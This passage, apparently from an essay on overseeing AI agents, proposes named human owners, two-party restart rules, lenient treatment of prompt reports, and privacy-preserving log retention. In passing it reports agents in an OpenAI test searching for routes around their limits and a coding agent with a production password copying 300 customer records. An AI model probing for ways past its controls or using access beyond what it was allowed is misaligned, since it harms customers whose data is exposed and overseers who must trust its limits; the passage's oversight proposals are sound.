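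The company should determine fault before it restarts the agent. On 7 July OpenAI resumed testing after closing the known routes, but it had not established why the agents had been looking for routes.

### An owner for every agent

These decisions go faster if each agent has a named human owner who knows what the agent is for, can pause it without asking permission, and responds to alerts about it. The owner needs a deputy for nights and weekends. When the owner changes jobs, the company should transfer the agent to someone else on the same day or switch it off.

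An agent's owner should not be able to close a case alone. The developer who gave the coding agent its production password has an interest in calling the incident a glitch, and Teixeira's supervisors showed how colleagues can play down a problem within their own team. A sensible rule would let either the owner or the security team pause the agent, but require both to agree before it restarts.

If a company punishes owners whenever their agents cause trouble, the owners will learn to restart the agents quietly instead of reporting the problem. It would do better to treat honest, prompt reports leniently and discipline only people who ignore or conceal alerts. The Air National Guard punished people for how they handled the Teixeira case, while Teixeira remained responsible for his own crime. An agent can't bear responsibility in that way, so a company has to decide beforehand what it expects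 of the agent's owner, developers and supplier.

### Logs about people

Investigating an agent can raise privacy problems, as investigating an employee does, because the agent's log is full of other people's information. A support agent's log contains customers' complaints and addresses. If an employee asks a personnel agent about sick leave for depression, that question is in the log too, and an analyst looking into a faulty tool call may read it.

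The company can reduce this exposure by storing the list of tool calls separately from their contents. An analyst could see that the coding agent read 300 customer records, and when, without seeing any names. To open the contents, the analyst would have to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the system would record who looked. Running the analysis on the company's own computers, as Hugging Face did, also keeps the data from passing to another firm.

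Log deletion is harder to arrange. Erasing logs after a few weeks helps protect privacy, but OpenAI's investigators needed records from May to understand what happened in July. Legal action after an incident may also require deletion to stop. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents. The company could delete the contents of routine runs after 30 days, keep the bare list of calls for a year, and suspend deletion only for runs connected to an open case.

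An inquiry into an agent can also become an inquiry into a person. If the log shows that the coding agent copied the 300 records because an engineer told it to, the engineer becomes the suspect. The agent can stay paused, but the engineer is entitled to the same legal review and interview that Elena would have had.
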